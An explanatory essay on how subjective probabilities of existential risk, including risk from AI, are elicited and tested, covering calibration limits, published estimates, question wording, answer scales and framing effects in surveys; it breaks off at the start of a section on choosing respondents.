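# How to elicit and test subjective probabilities of existential risk

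## What these estimates are, and why ordinary checks fail

An existential risk estimate is a probability assigned to humanity dying out, or permanently losing most of its prospects, usually by a stated date. For a few hazards, such as asteroid impacts, scientists can calculate this probability largely from physical records. For nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI), the records are thin or absent, and most published estimates come from asking people what they believe. Such an estimate is a subjective probability, or *credence*, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. An *elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to state their credences as numbers.

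Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His remark led Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, to ask what a sensible estimate would look like. Also in September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported the forecasts of a panel of experts, who gave a catastrophe related to AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance of happening by 2050.

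### Credences, frequencies and models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sorts the meanings of "probability" into three broad concepts. The first is the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim, as when geological data make a Californian earthquake probable. The second is a particular person's confidence, or credence. The third is a physical feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone thinks, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. The standard mathematical rules require probabilities to lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive outcomes happens to equal the sum of their probabilities. These rules limit how a person's credences may fit together but don't set the starting values. Someone who gives extinction 10% and survival 90% obeys them, and so does someone who gives 0.1% and 99.9%.

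A frequency, by contrast, is a count of how often something has happened. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. Even this estimate involves judgement, because the record is mostly of ancestors who did not depend on power grids and world trade.

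Some estimates come from models. To estimate the chance that influenza research starts a pandemic, an analyst can multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails. The arithmetic is sound, but the analyst has to choose the inputs. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, cite two groups that applied the same simple model to this risk and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. When data don't settle an input, the analyst has to use a credence, so the output is partly a credence too.

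### What counts as the catastrophe

Human extinction is the simplest event to define, but it leaves out outcomes that many researchers consider about as bad. Greaves (2023) lists several in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*: a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and a climate that permanently supports far fewer people. The broader term *existential catastrophe* covers these as well as extinction. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A *global catastrophe* is a disaster short of extinction that kills a large share of humanity, and each study sets its own threshold for that share.

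The severity threshold can affect the answer more than anything else in the question. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked how likely it was that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. The median answers were 60%, 5% and 0.05%, respectively.

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's credence in an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Reports of one person's view can differ for the same reason. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10–25%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports his estimate as a 25%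 chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Anyone comparing Amodei's figure with the expert panel's 2% would first have to find out which event he meant.

### Calibration, and the missing record

The ordinary way to check probabilities is to measure their *calibration*, which is how closely they match the frequency with which the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on close to 30 of every 100 days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Repeating the count at 10%, 50% and 90% shows how well calibrated she is at those levels. Rain on a single 30% day is not an error, so the check requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

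Forecasts of extinction never accumulate into a set that can be checked against outcomes. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Nothing comparable has happened before, so there is also no past rate on which to base an estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, found that they disagreed more about hazards without such a rate, such as AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, than about hazards with precedents, such as cybercrime.

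Waiting does not help much either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford observes that this method falls short when the prediction is that everyone will die. The only result anybody can ever record is survival, which always favours whoever gave the lower number, but only slightly. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction this century a probability of 10%, another gives it 1%, and humanity survives. The first forecast implied a 0.90 probability of survival and the second 0.99, a ratio of 1.1. After a century of waiting, an observer who had trusted the two equally would lean towards the lower forecast by only 52 to 48.

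People would survive an existential catastrophe short of extinction, but they may not know that it was existential. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship, which is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. People living just after the takeover could not be certain that it would last.

Small probabilities are hard to check even for events that repeat. Suppose someone correctly assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of a long list of separate disasters. After 1,000 resolved cases, there is still a 37% chance (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times) that none has happened, so a clean record barely separates 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Ruling out a true rate above 1 in 1,000 at the conventional 95% confidence level takes about 3,000 cases without a disaster. Detecting that a forecaster's probabilities are half what they should be takes roughly 10,000 cases. With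 that many, we would expect 10 disasters if the forecasts are right and 20 if the true rate is double, and chance will seldom make one look like the other. The cases also have to be independent, and a forecast of extinction per century yields only one case per century.

Roger Cooke's "classical" method of elicitation tests experts on questions with known answers, then gives more weight to those who did well when estimating the unknown ones. Beard and colleagues doubt that this carries over to existential risk, because nobody knows how success at short-range prediction relates to success at predicting distant and unprecedented events. *Superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, lost much of their edge on questions more than twelve months ahead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports a similar gap for AI forecasters, which now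 equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, though researchers still have to learn how this success decays on other kinds.

### The published numbers

Michael Aird's 2020 database records several of the early published estimates. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity avoids extinction for five centuries at perhaps 70%. In 2002 Nick Bostrom thought the chance of existential disaster was probably at least 25%, and in 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. These were individual judgements about different events over different periods.

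In an early attempt to collect many judgements at once, Sandberg and Bostrom circulated an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. The participants' median best guess for the probability of extinction from all causes before 2100 was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. The respondents were also not a random sample of any wider group, because they were all attending the conference.

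In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave the best-known estimate since then, a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe by 2120. He asked readers to treat his numbers as showing only the right order of magnitude.

| Hazard | Sandberg and Bostrom: median for extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | about 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
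| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 19% | about 17% |

The totals are similar, but they only weakly support each other. They describe different events, and the two sources' estimates for nuclear war differ tenfold. They also may not be independent. Aird warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen each other's estimates or talked at length.

Some numbers came to be treated as evidence only because people repeated them. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* traces one person's habitual figure of "5–19%" per century to its sources. Part of it came from the 2008 questionnaire, both directly and through a magazine article that cited it. Another part came from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which adopted a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction as a modelling assumption. That compounds to 9.5%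 over a century. Aird left the Stern figure out of the database because nobody had meant it as an estimate.

Aird's entries for AI alone range from 0.05%, for one pathway over a century, to 50%, with no time frame. Later projects, including the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tried to control the questions and incentives much more tightly.

### Classifying the methods

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, complained that none of the existing estimates rested on a rigorous method, and compared seven that researchers could use. Four were established:

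- Simple elicitation: a person reflects on the whole question and states one number.
- The "whole evidence Bayesian" approach: the assessor divides the risk into mutually exclusive threats and judges the probability and danger of each.
- Evidential reasoning: the assessor states what each piece of evidence contributes, apart from any prior opinion. Human adaptability might lend 30% to survival over the next thousand years and 10% to extinction, with the remaining 60% uncommitted. A formula then combines the pieces.
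- Bayesian networks: diagrams of linked causes, with a table of conditional probabilities for every link.

Tonn and Stiefel added three newer methods. In one, the assessor imagines extinction scenarios until few are left to imagine, then judges what share of all possible futures they make up. The other two are influence modelling, based on scans of current trends, and a computer-intensive simulation of possible worlds. Tonn and Stiefel advised combining methods and showing a panel of experts all the results before asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues disagreed with that last step because they thought it would blend different perspectives into one and introduce bias.

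Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They sorted the methods behind these claims into ten types, in four families, and informally rated each for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use by a small research group, and usefulness to policy.

| Family | Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Abstract arguments, e.g. from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
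| Modelling | Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Modelling | Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Modelling | Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Modelling | Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Subjective | Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Subjective | Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
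| Structured | Weighted averages | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured | Guided elicitation, e.g. in rounds with feedback | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured | Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The reviewers tended to give low ratings to the methods that anyone can use. These ratings are their own opinions, but the pattern is plausible. Such methods are also popular, as 45% of the sources in the review relied at least partly on someone's opinion without reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. These included every source on AI.

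### Two people who say 10%

Suppose that Ana and Ben both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 10%. Ana reached her estimate by weighing particular findings about how AI systems behave and how governments respond to danger. Ben chose 10% because it seemed to roughly match how uneasy he feels. What difference between them should we be able to observe?

If two forecasters give the same probability, the outcome can't distinguish them because they get the same score. Asking how they arrived at it is a start, but people can come up with reasons afterward. Some forecasters acknowledge that these estimates can be unstable or intuitive. In 2019, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the risk of failing to align AI with human aims reduces the future's expected value by about 10%, and added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Geoffrey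 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN in 2026 that people who give such probabilities are reporting a gut feeling. His own estimate is 10–20%, according to Scribner.

Christiano's remark suggests testing an estimate by asking for it twice. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall did this with experts on sea-level rise, two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. Beard and colleagues point out that a changed answer may be noise or may reflect something the expert has learned in between. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the estimate is reliable either, because Ben can remember that he is a 10% person and repeat that figure.

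A better check is whether the estimate depends on the evidence. If Ana bases her 10% on certain findings, her estimate should have been different without them, and she should be able to say in advance which future events would raise it and by roughly how much. Ben's estimate may stay the same whatever happens, or it may change with his mood and the wording of the question. Ana could pass this check and still be wrong, because she could be weighing real evidence badly.

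A feeling can be informative. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is deteriorating before she can say why, and her colleagues have good reason to listen because hundreds of past outcomes have corrected her hunches. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on their sense of existential risk.

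## Wording the question and choosing the answer scale

Before anyone can ask what Ana's 10% depends on, she and her questioner have to agree on which event it refers to, the date by which the event must happen, what she should take for granted, and what must have caused the event. The questioner also has to choose a scale for her answer. Different scales can express the same probability, as 5% and "1 in 20" do, but in one experiment, a new scale and a list of examples changed the median answer by a factor of 750,000.

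### The event

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent about six months on definitions. Ezra Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that definitions in earlier writing about AI risk ranged from AI annoying people to AI causing human extinction. The organisers therefore gave participants about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe before asking them for a number.

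According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. The superforecasters' median forecast was 9% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 1% for extinction, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

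The lower figure is no surprise, because 5,000 survivors is a very demanding threshold. With 8 billion people alive, an event would have to kill 99.99994% of them to meet it. One that killed 99% would leave 80 million survivors, 16,000 times the threshold. People in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war and probably the nuclear winter after it, and even the worst pandemic might not reach some isolated tribe.

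In a comment on a post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Vasco Grilo guessed that many of the forecasters had instead estimated the chance of losing 99% to 99.99% of the population. He suggested asking about several death tolls between the two thresholds. This would be an easy check, and useful because people can be insensitive to the size of a disaster. Anyone who gives the same probability to "99% die" and to "fewer than 5,000 survive" is either certain that the first leads to the second or hasn't used the definition.

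Questions that define catastrophe by death toll also leave out catastrophes that most people survive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is closer to what philosophers mean by existential catastrophe. But a respondent who answers 10% might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse, and nobody can tell which from the answer.

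Public statements are worded even more loosely. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate using the word "could". A 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does so. A day later, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano on the "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano was describing a different event and gave no number or date, so his remark can't be used to confirm or contradict Hubinger's figure.

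### The time limit

The CBS headline also lacks a deadline. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which quotes the BBC, gives the deadline as within the next decade. A 10% risk over ten years averages just over 1% a year, but without a deadline the same 10% could be spread over a thousand years.

To compare estimates with different deadlines, we can convert them to a common period. If the probability of catastrophe is *r* in every year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the period is

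1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of catastrophe. Adding up the yearly risks gives 20%, which is close because the yearly risk is small, but the error grows at higher rates. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* summarises a study in which the median expert thought that certain AI milestones would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Held for a century, those rates give a 26% and a 78% chance of at least one such epidemic, while adding up the higher rate would give an impossible 150%.

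The formula also runs backwards. Toby Ord's 1 in 6 over a century corresponds to 0.18% a year.

These conversions assume that the yearly risk stays the same, which is reasonable for asteroids but a poor assumption for a technology that is changing quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave median probabilities of extinction from AI of 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. These figures imply a yearly risk more than 500 times as high in the second half of the century as in the 2020s. Carrying the 2030 figure forward at a constant rate would give about 0.001% by 2100, while the superforecasters' own figure was nearly 400 times as high. Asking for probabilities by two or three dates is therefore safer than converting from one.

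Asking about a very long horizon can make opposing groups' forecasts look similar. In a later project, the institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%. The organisers then asked both groups about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including a fall of 50% or more in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing. The sceptics now said 30% and the worried group 40%. Karger told 80,000 Hours that both groups are concerned and disagree strongly about timing. That may be right, but the second question changed the event as well as the deadline. At a constant rate, 0.1% by 2100 grows to only a little over 1% in 1,000 years. The other 29 points must come from the wider event, from a belief that later centuries will be more dangerous, or from people thinking differently when asked about 1,000 years.

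### What the respondent should assume

A question can ask for an unconditional probability or ask the respondent to assume something first. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI was unconditional. Astral Codex Ten reports that the median rose to 1% when the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, exists by 2070.

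The two numbers are linked. Write *E* for extinction and *A* for AGI arriving by 2070. Then

P(*E*) = P(*A*) × P(*E* if *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*E* if not *A*).

Neither term on the right can be negative. So for one person who holds both figures, P(*A*) × 1% can be at most 0.38%, and the probability of AGI by 2070 can be at most 38%. This is only a rough guide for the superforecasters as a group, because group medians don't have to satisfy the equation. A forecaster who was sure of AGI by 2070, and thought it exactly as dangerous as the superforecasters did, would have answered 1% to both questions.

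Assumptions about policy are easier to overlook. Suppose Carla thinks the risk is 20% if governments do nothing new and 5% if they act, and that there is a 60% chance they will act. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%, or 11%. Dev agrees with all three estimates but takes the question to assume no new policies, so he answers 20%. A survey would show them disagreeing about the risk when they had only interpreted the question differently.

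Conditional probabilities are also more useful to decision-makers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, that a 20% forecast doesn't show whether a given course of action would change that probability. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris likewise want to ask how likely an outcome is if society adopts one policy or another.

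### The cause, and what the 2023 survey found

Hazards can overlap. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen, the resulting catastrophe could count as one from AI or from engineered disease. A respondent who counts it under both and then adds up the hazards will overstate the total. In its later project, the institute settled this for AI by defining the hazard to include harm from misuse as well as from systems that pursue the wrong goals.

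Surveys that define the cause differently are hard to compare. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum post, reported much higher estimates than those given by people at a conference on global catastrophic risk. To explain the difference, a commenter pointed out that the conference attendees had estimated only the risk of extinction by 2100 from "superintelligent AI", and suggested that they may have thought this made up less than a quarter of the existential risk from AI. The commenter could not rule out other explanations, such as the survey's respondents knowing that its organiser was worried about AI.

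Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the wording within one survey. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They randomly assigned each respondent at most one version of the extinction question. The outcome in every version was extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| What the outcome had to result from | Respondents | Mean | Median |
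|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The last row is odd. Losing control of advanced AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of those ways together, yet its median is twice as high. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is too large to easily attribute to chance, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%. Each researcher answered only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, and therefore seem more probable, to respondents who read about it.

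The 100-year limit, on the other hand, made hardly any difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the small fall in the mean could be due to chance. Perhaps the researchers think nearly all the risk lies in this century, or perhaps many of them didn't consider the deadline. Medians can also miss small differences, because people like to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

Another question asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes for humanity ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, have pushed the mean above those in the table. A likely reason it was lower is that the answers had to add up to 100%, so someone who would put 50% on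 extinction in a stand-alone question would have only 50% left for all the other outcomes.

### Equivalent questions with different answers

The same survey provides two more warnings, both about dates rather than extinction. To find out when people expect a milestone, a surveyor can name a year and ask for the probability that it will have happened by then, or name a probability and ask for the year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 round, calls the two questions logically equivalent but finds that respondents "do not treat them as logically equivalent". In 2023, researchers who answered for fixed years gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 34 years, while those who answered for fixed probabilities gave the same chance within 17. The question format caused this gap, and Grace and colleagues don't know which format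 is more accurate, so their headline date of 2047 gives both equal weight.

The other warning comes from a larger wording effect. One set of respondents (1,714 people) estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another set (774 people) estimated the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the aggregate forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also shown gaps of more than 60 years.

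Grace and colleagues treat this as a framing effect so far as the two descriptions refer to the same event, but they list other differences. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured machines actually taking over the jobs, although they were told to consider "feasibility, not adoption". This misreading is easy to make, as Sarma and colleagues also describe the occupations estimate as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

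These answers are best read as a record of opinion in late 2023, though the journal version came out only in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the survey the most recent large one of experts. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. We can't infer a probability from this opinion about policy, because a researcher might want a halt if she thinks the risk of extinction is 50%, or if she thinks it is 1% and finds that far too high.

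### Very small probabilities

Everything so far concerns probabilities of a few per cent or more. Many estimates of existential risk are much smaller. People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris compare this to the Heisenberg effect in physics, in which measuring a thing disturbs it. An interviewer can't avoid the problem by being careful, because asking the question brings the event to mind.

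Whether people can tell tiny probabilities apart matters for policy. Some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, a thousandfold difference, society should treat the smaller figure as the larger one and restrict the technology accordingly. Stan Pinsent replied to the institute's post that people probably say 0.001% when they mean something smaller far more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about anything as unlikely as 0.000001%. If he is right, treating the smaller figure as the larger one would correct for a mistake that people rarely make.

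The ordinary percentage scale adds further error. If respondents stick to whole numbers, a person who believes in a risk of 1 in 10,000 has to choose between 0%, which means the risk is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey of the US public on extinction from AI by 2100 in which the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%. Some people who answered 1% may have meant "almost certainly not" and picked the smallest number that came to mind.

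A line marked from 0 to 100 has the same defect. On a ten-centimetre line, all probabilities below 1% fall within one millimetre. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale that doctors used in building a medical decision model, with words placed near the numbers as separate landmarks. Its designers added "(almost)" to the expressions at both ends to show where very small and very large probabilities belong, but the scale still has no room to distinguish one small probability from another.

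Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list finer answer scales among the things that make geopolitical forecasts more accurate. However, Karger notes that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

On a logarithmic scale, each step divides the probability by ten, so the stretch from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is as long as the stretch from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Pinsent proposed a version in words, in which respondents first choose a power-of-ten range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and then narrow it down. The drawback is that the layout of the scale influences answers. Respondents who are unsure and drift towards the middle will move towards 50% on a percentage line, but towards about 1 in 32,000 on a logarithmic scale running from certainty to 1 in a billion.

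Comparing a risk with a reference event avoids abstract numbers. The institute planned to try a method from the study of perception, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. This can get an answer from people who refuse to give a figure. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, won't put a number on extinction from AI, but he has called it less likely than extinction by asteroid. Ord's estimate for asteroids is about one in a million, according to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), so anyone who accepts both statements has an upper limit for the probability of extinction from AI. The method works only if respondents know roughly how likely the reference event is, and the reference can itself become an anchor, pulling answers towards its own probability.

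Tiny answers are also suspect for a reason unrelated to the scale. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation gives 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the flaw alone contributes 1 in a million, a thousand times more than the calculation. They use the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. This doesn't make every small risk large, since the result depends on how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed. But a person who sincerely answers 1 in 30 million is claiming to be extremely sure of her reasoning.

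*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that on each of four extinction questions in the 2022 tournament, between five and ten of roughly 160 answers were exactly zero, and most of these came from superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. Few people who type it can mean that, and they probably mean "too small to bother with". A few zeros barely move a median, but a single zero makes a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers) zero. The analysis therefore leaves zeros out of its averages, which biases them upwards because it removes the people who thought the risk was smallest. It is better to ask respondents when they enter a zero whether they mean impossible or just less than one in a billion.

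### The experiment on the public

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the tournament. The longer 2023 report also describes a survey that put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers first showed people the probabilities of ten events, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). They then asked respondents to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These medians were lower than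 in the earlier survey by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively. (Some later accounts give 1 in 30 million for extinction from all causes, but the report gives it for AI alone.)

The risk itself had not changed, so at least one set of answers must be badly wrong. We can't assume that the percentages were inflated and the odds show what people really think. The 1 in 15 million figure covers every cause of extinction, yet it is about 15 times smaller than Ord's estimate for asteroids alone. Most of these graduates probably had no settled belief about the probability of extinction, and made up an answer on the spot from whatever cues the question contained.

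The design doesn't reveal which part of the question did it, because two things changed together.

| | No list of rare events | List of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in per cent | median 5% | not asked |
| Answer as "1 in X" | not asked | median 1 in 15 million |

Readers of the institute's announcement debated the combinations of answer format and examples that had not been tested. One thought the format alone was enough to change the answers, because people mostly see odds used for long shots such as lotteries and percentages for things like elections. Another expected the examples to matter more and proposed testing both missing combinations. In one version, people would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. In the other, they would answer in odds after seeing only familiar examples, such as a die landing on five or the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in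 a car accident. The order of the surveys may also have affected the answers, since everyone in the follow-up had already encountered the subject.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's participants to be less affected by the answer format. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, so the format was less likely to influence their answers, and superforecasters are used to moving between percentages and odds. The employee also said that the team had thought a good deal about framing but not much about this kind, and that the size of the effect had surprised them.

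This is plausible, but an effect of nearly a millionfold could be much smaller among experts and still matter. The reader who raised the problem agreed that experts would be less affected, but pointed out that if their answers fell by only three or four powers of ten, a median of 2% would become something like 1 in 50,000. That would change most people's view of what experts believe about AI. Grace and colleagues allow that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents on some scale. They doubt it would be drastic, because researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. This is weak reassurance, since people who were already worried are also likely to have thought about it more.

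The experts in the tournament were also given anchors. Their briefing material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' final median was 3%. One participant suspected that others had taken Ord's 10%, which the material also mentioned, as the pessimists' view and had not wanted to go above it. We can't tell how much these figures affected the forecasts without a comparison group that never saw them.

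In September 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute announced on a forum that it planned to test whether well-paid top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they judge such probabilities accurately in simulated worlds where the true answer is known. By November 2025 it had posted seven more pieces of research on the same forum, on subjects from biosecurity to the forecasting skill of language models, but none of them was about how to elicit low probabilities. The best evidence about format still comes from college graduates, and the claim that experts are steadier is an educated guess.

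### Repairing a question

Here is a question of the kind that people ask in interviews: "How likely is it that AI could wipe us out?" It doesn't say whether "wipe us out" includes a collapse that leaves millions alive. It has no deadline, "could" invites an answer about what AI might be capable of, and a listener may or may not assume that governments will respond. A better version is longer and duller:

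> What is the probability that, at some point between today and 31 December 2100, fewer than 5,000 human beings are alive, and that this would not have happened without the actions of AI systems, whether or not people directed them? Your answer should allow for how likely you think it is that anyone builds more advanced AI and that governments pass new laws.

The respondent then answers in two steps. She first chooses a band: above 1 in 10, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and so on down to below 1 in a billion, with "impossible" as a separate choice. She then gives an exact figure, which the screen shows both as a percentage and as 1 in N. A random half of the respondents see a list of common and rare reference events before they answer. If the two halves give widely different answers, the surveyor knows that the list affects the answers and can report the size of the effect.

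The repaired question still doesn't cover disempowerment, so that needs its own question, as does the probability that at least 99% of people die. Separate questions that set a deadline of 2050, or that assume governments pass no new laws, would show how much the estimate depends on timing and policy.

A surveyor who collects several answers from one person can also check whether they fit together. Pinsent gives the example of a respondent who assigns a 1% probability to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics. The survey would show her that these answers attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and let her revise them.

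Suppose Carla answered the interview question with 10%. In the longer version, she gives 8% to permanent disempowerment without mass death, 0.5% to AI killing at least 99% of humanity, and 0.5% to fewer than 5,000 survivors. The program shows her that these figures imply that a disaster that kills 99% is certain to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. She hadn't meant that, so she lowers the last figure to 0.1%.

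## Choosing who answers and combining their answers

Careful wording doesn't stop different groups from giving very different answers to the same question. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question and got a median of 10%. In March 2026 an audience at Harvard University answered almost the same question with a median somewhere between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median, and much of that difference comes from who answered.

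### What each group knows

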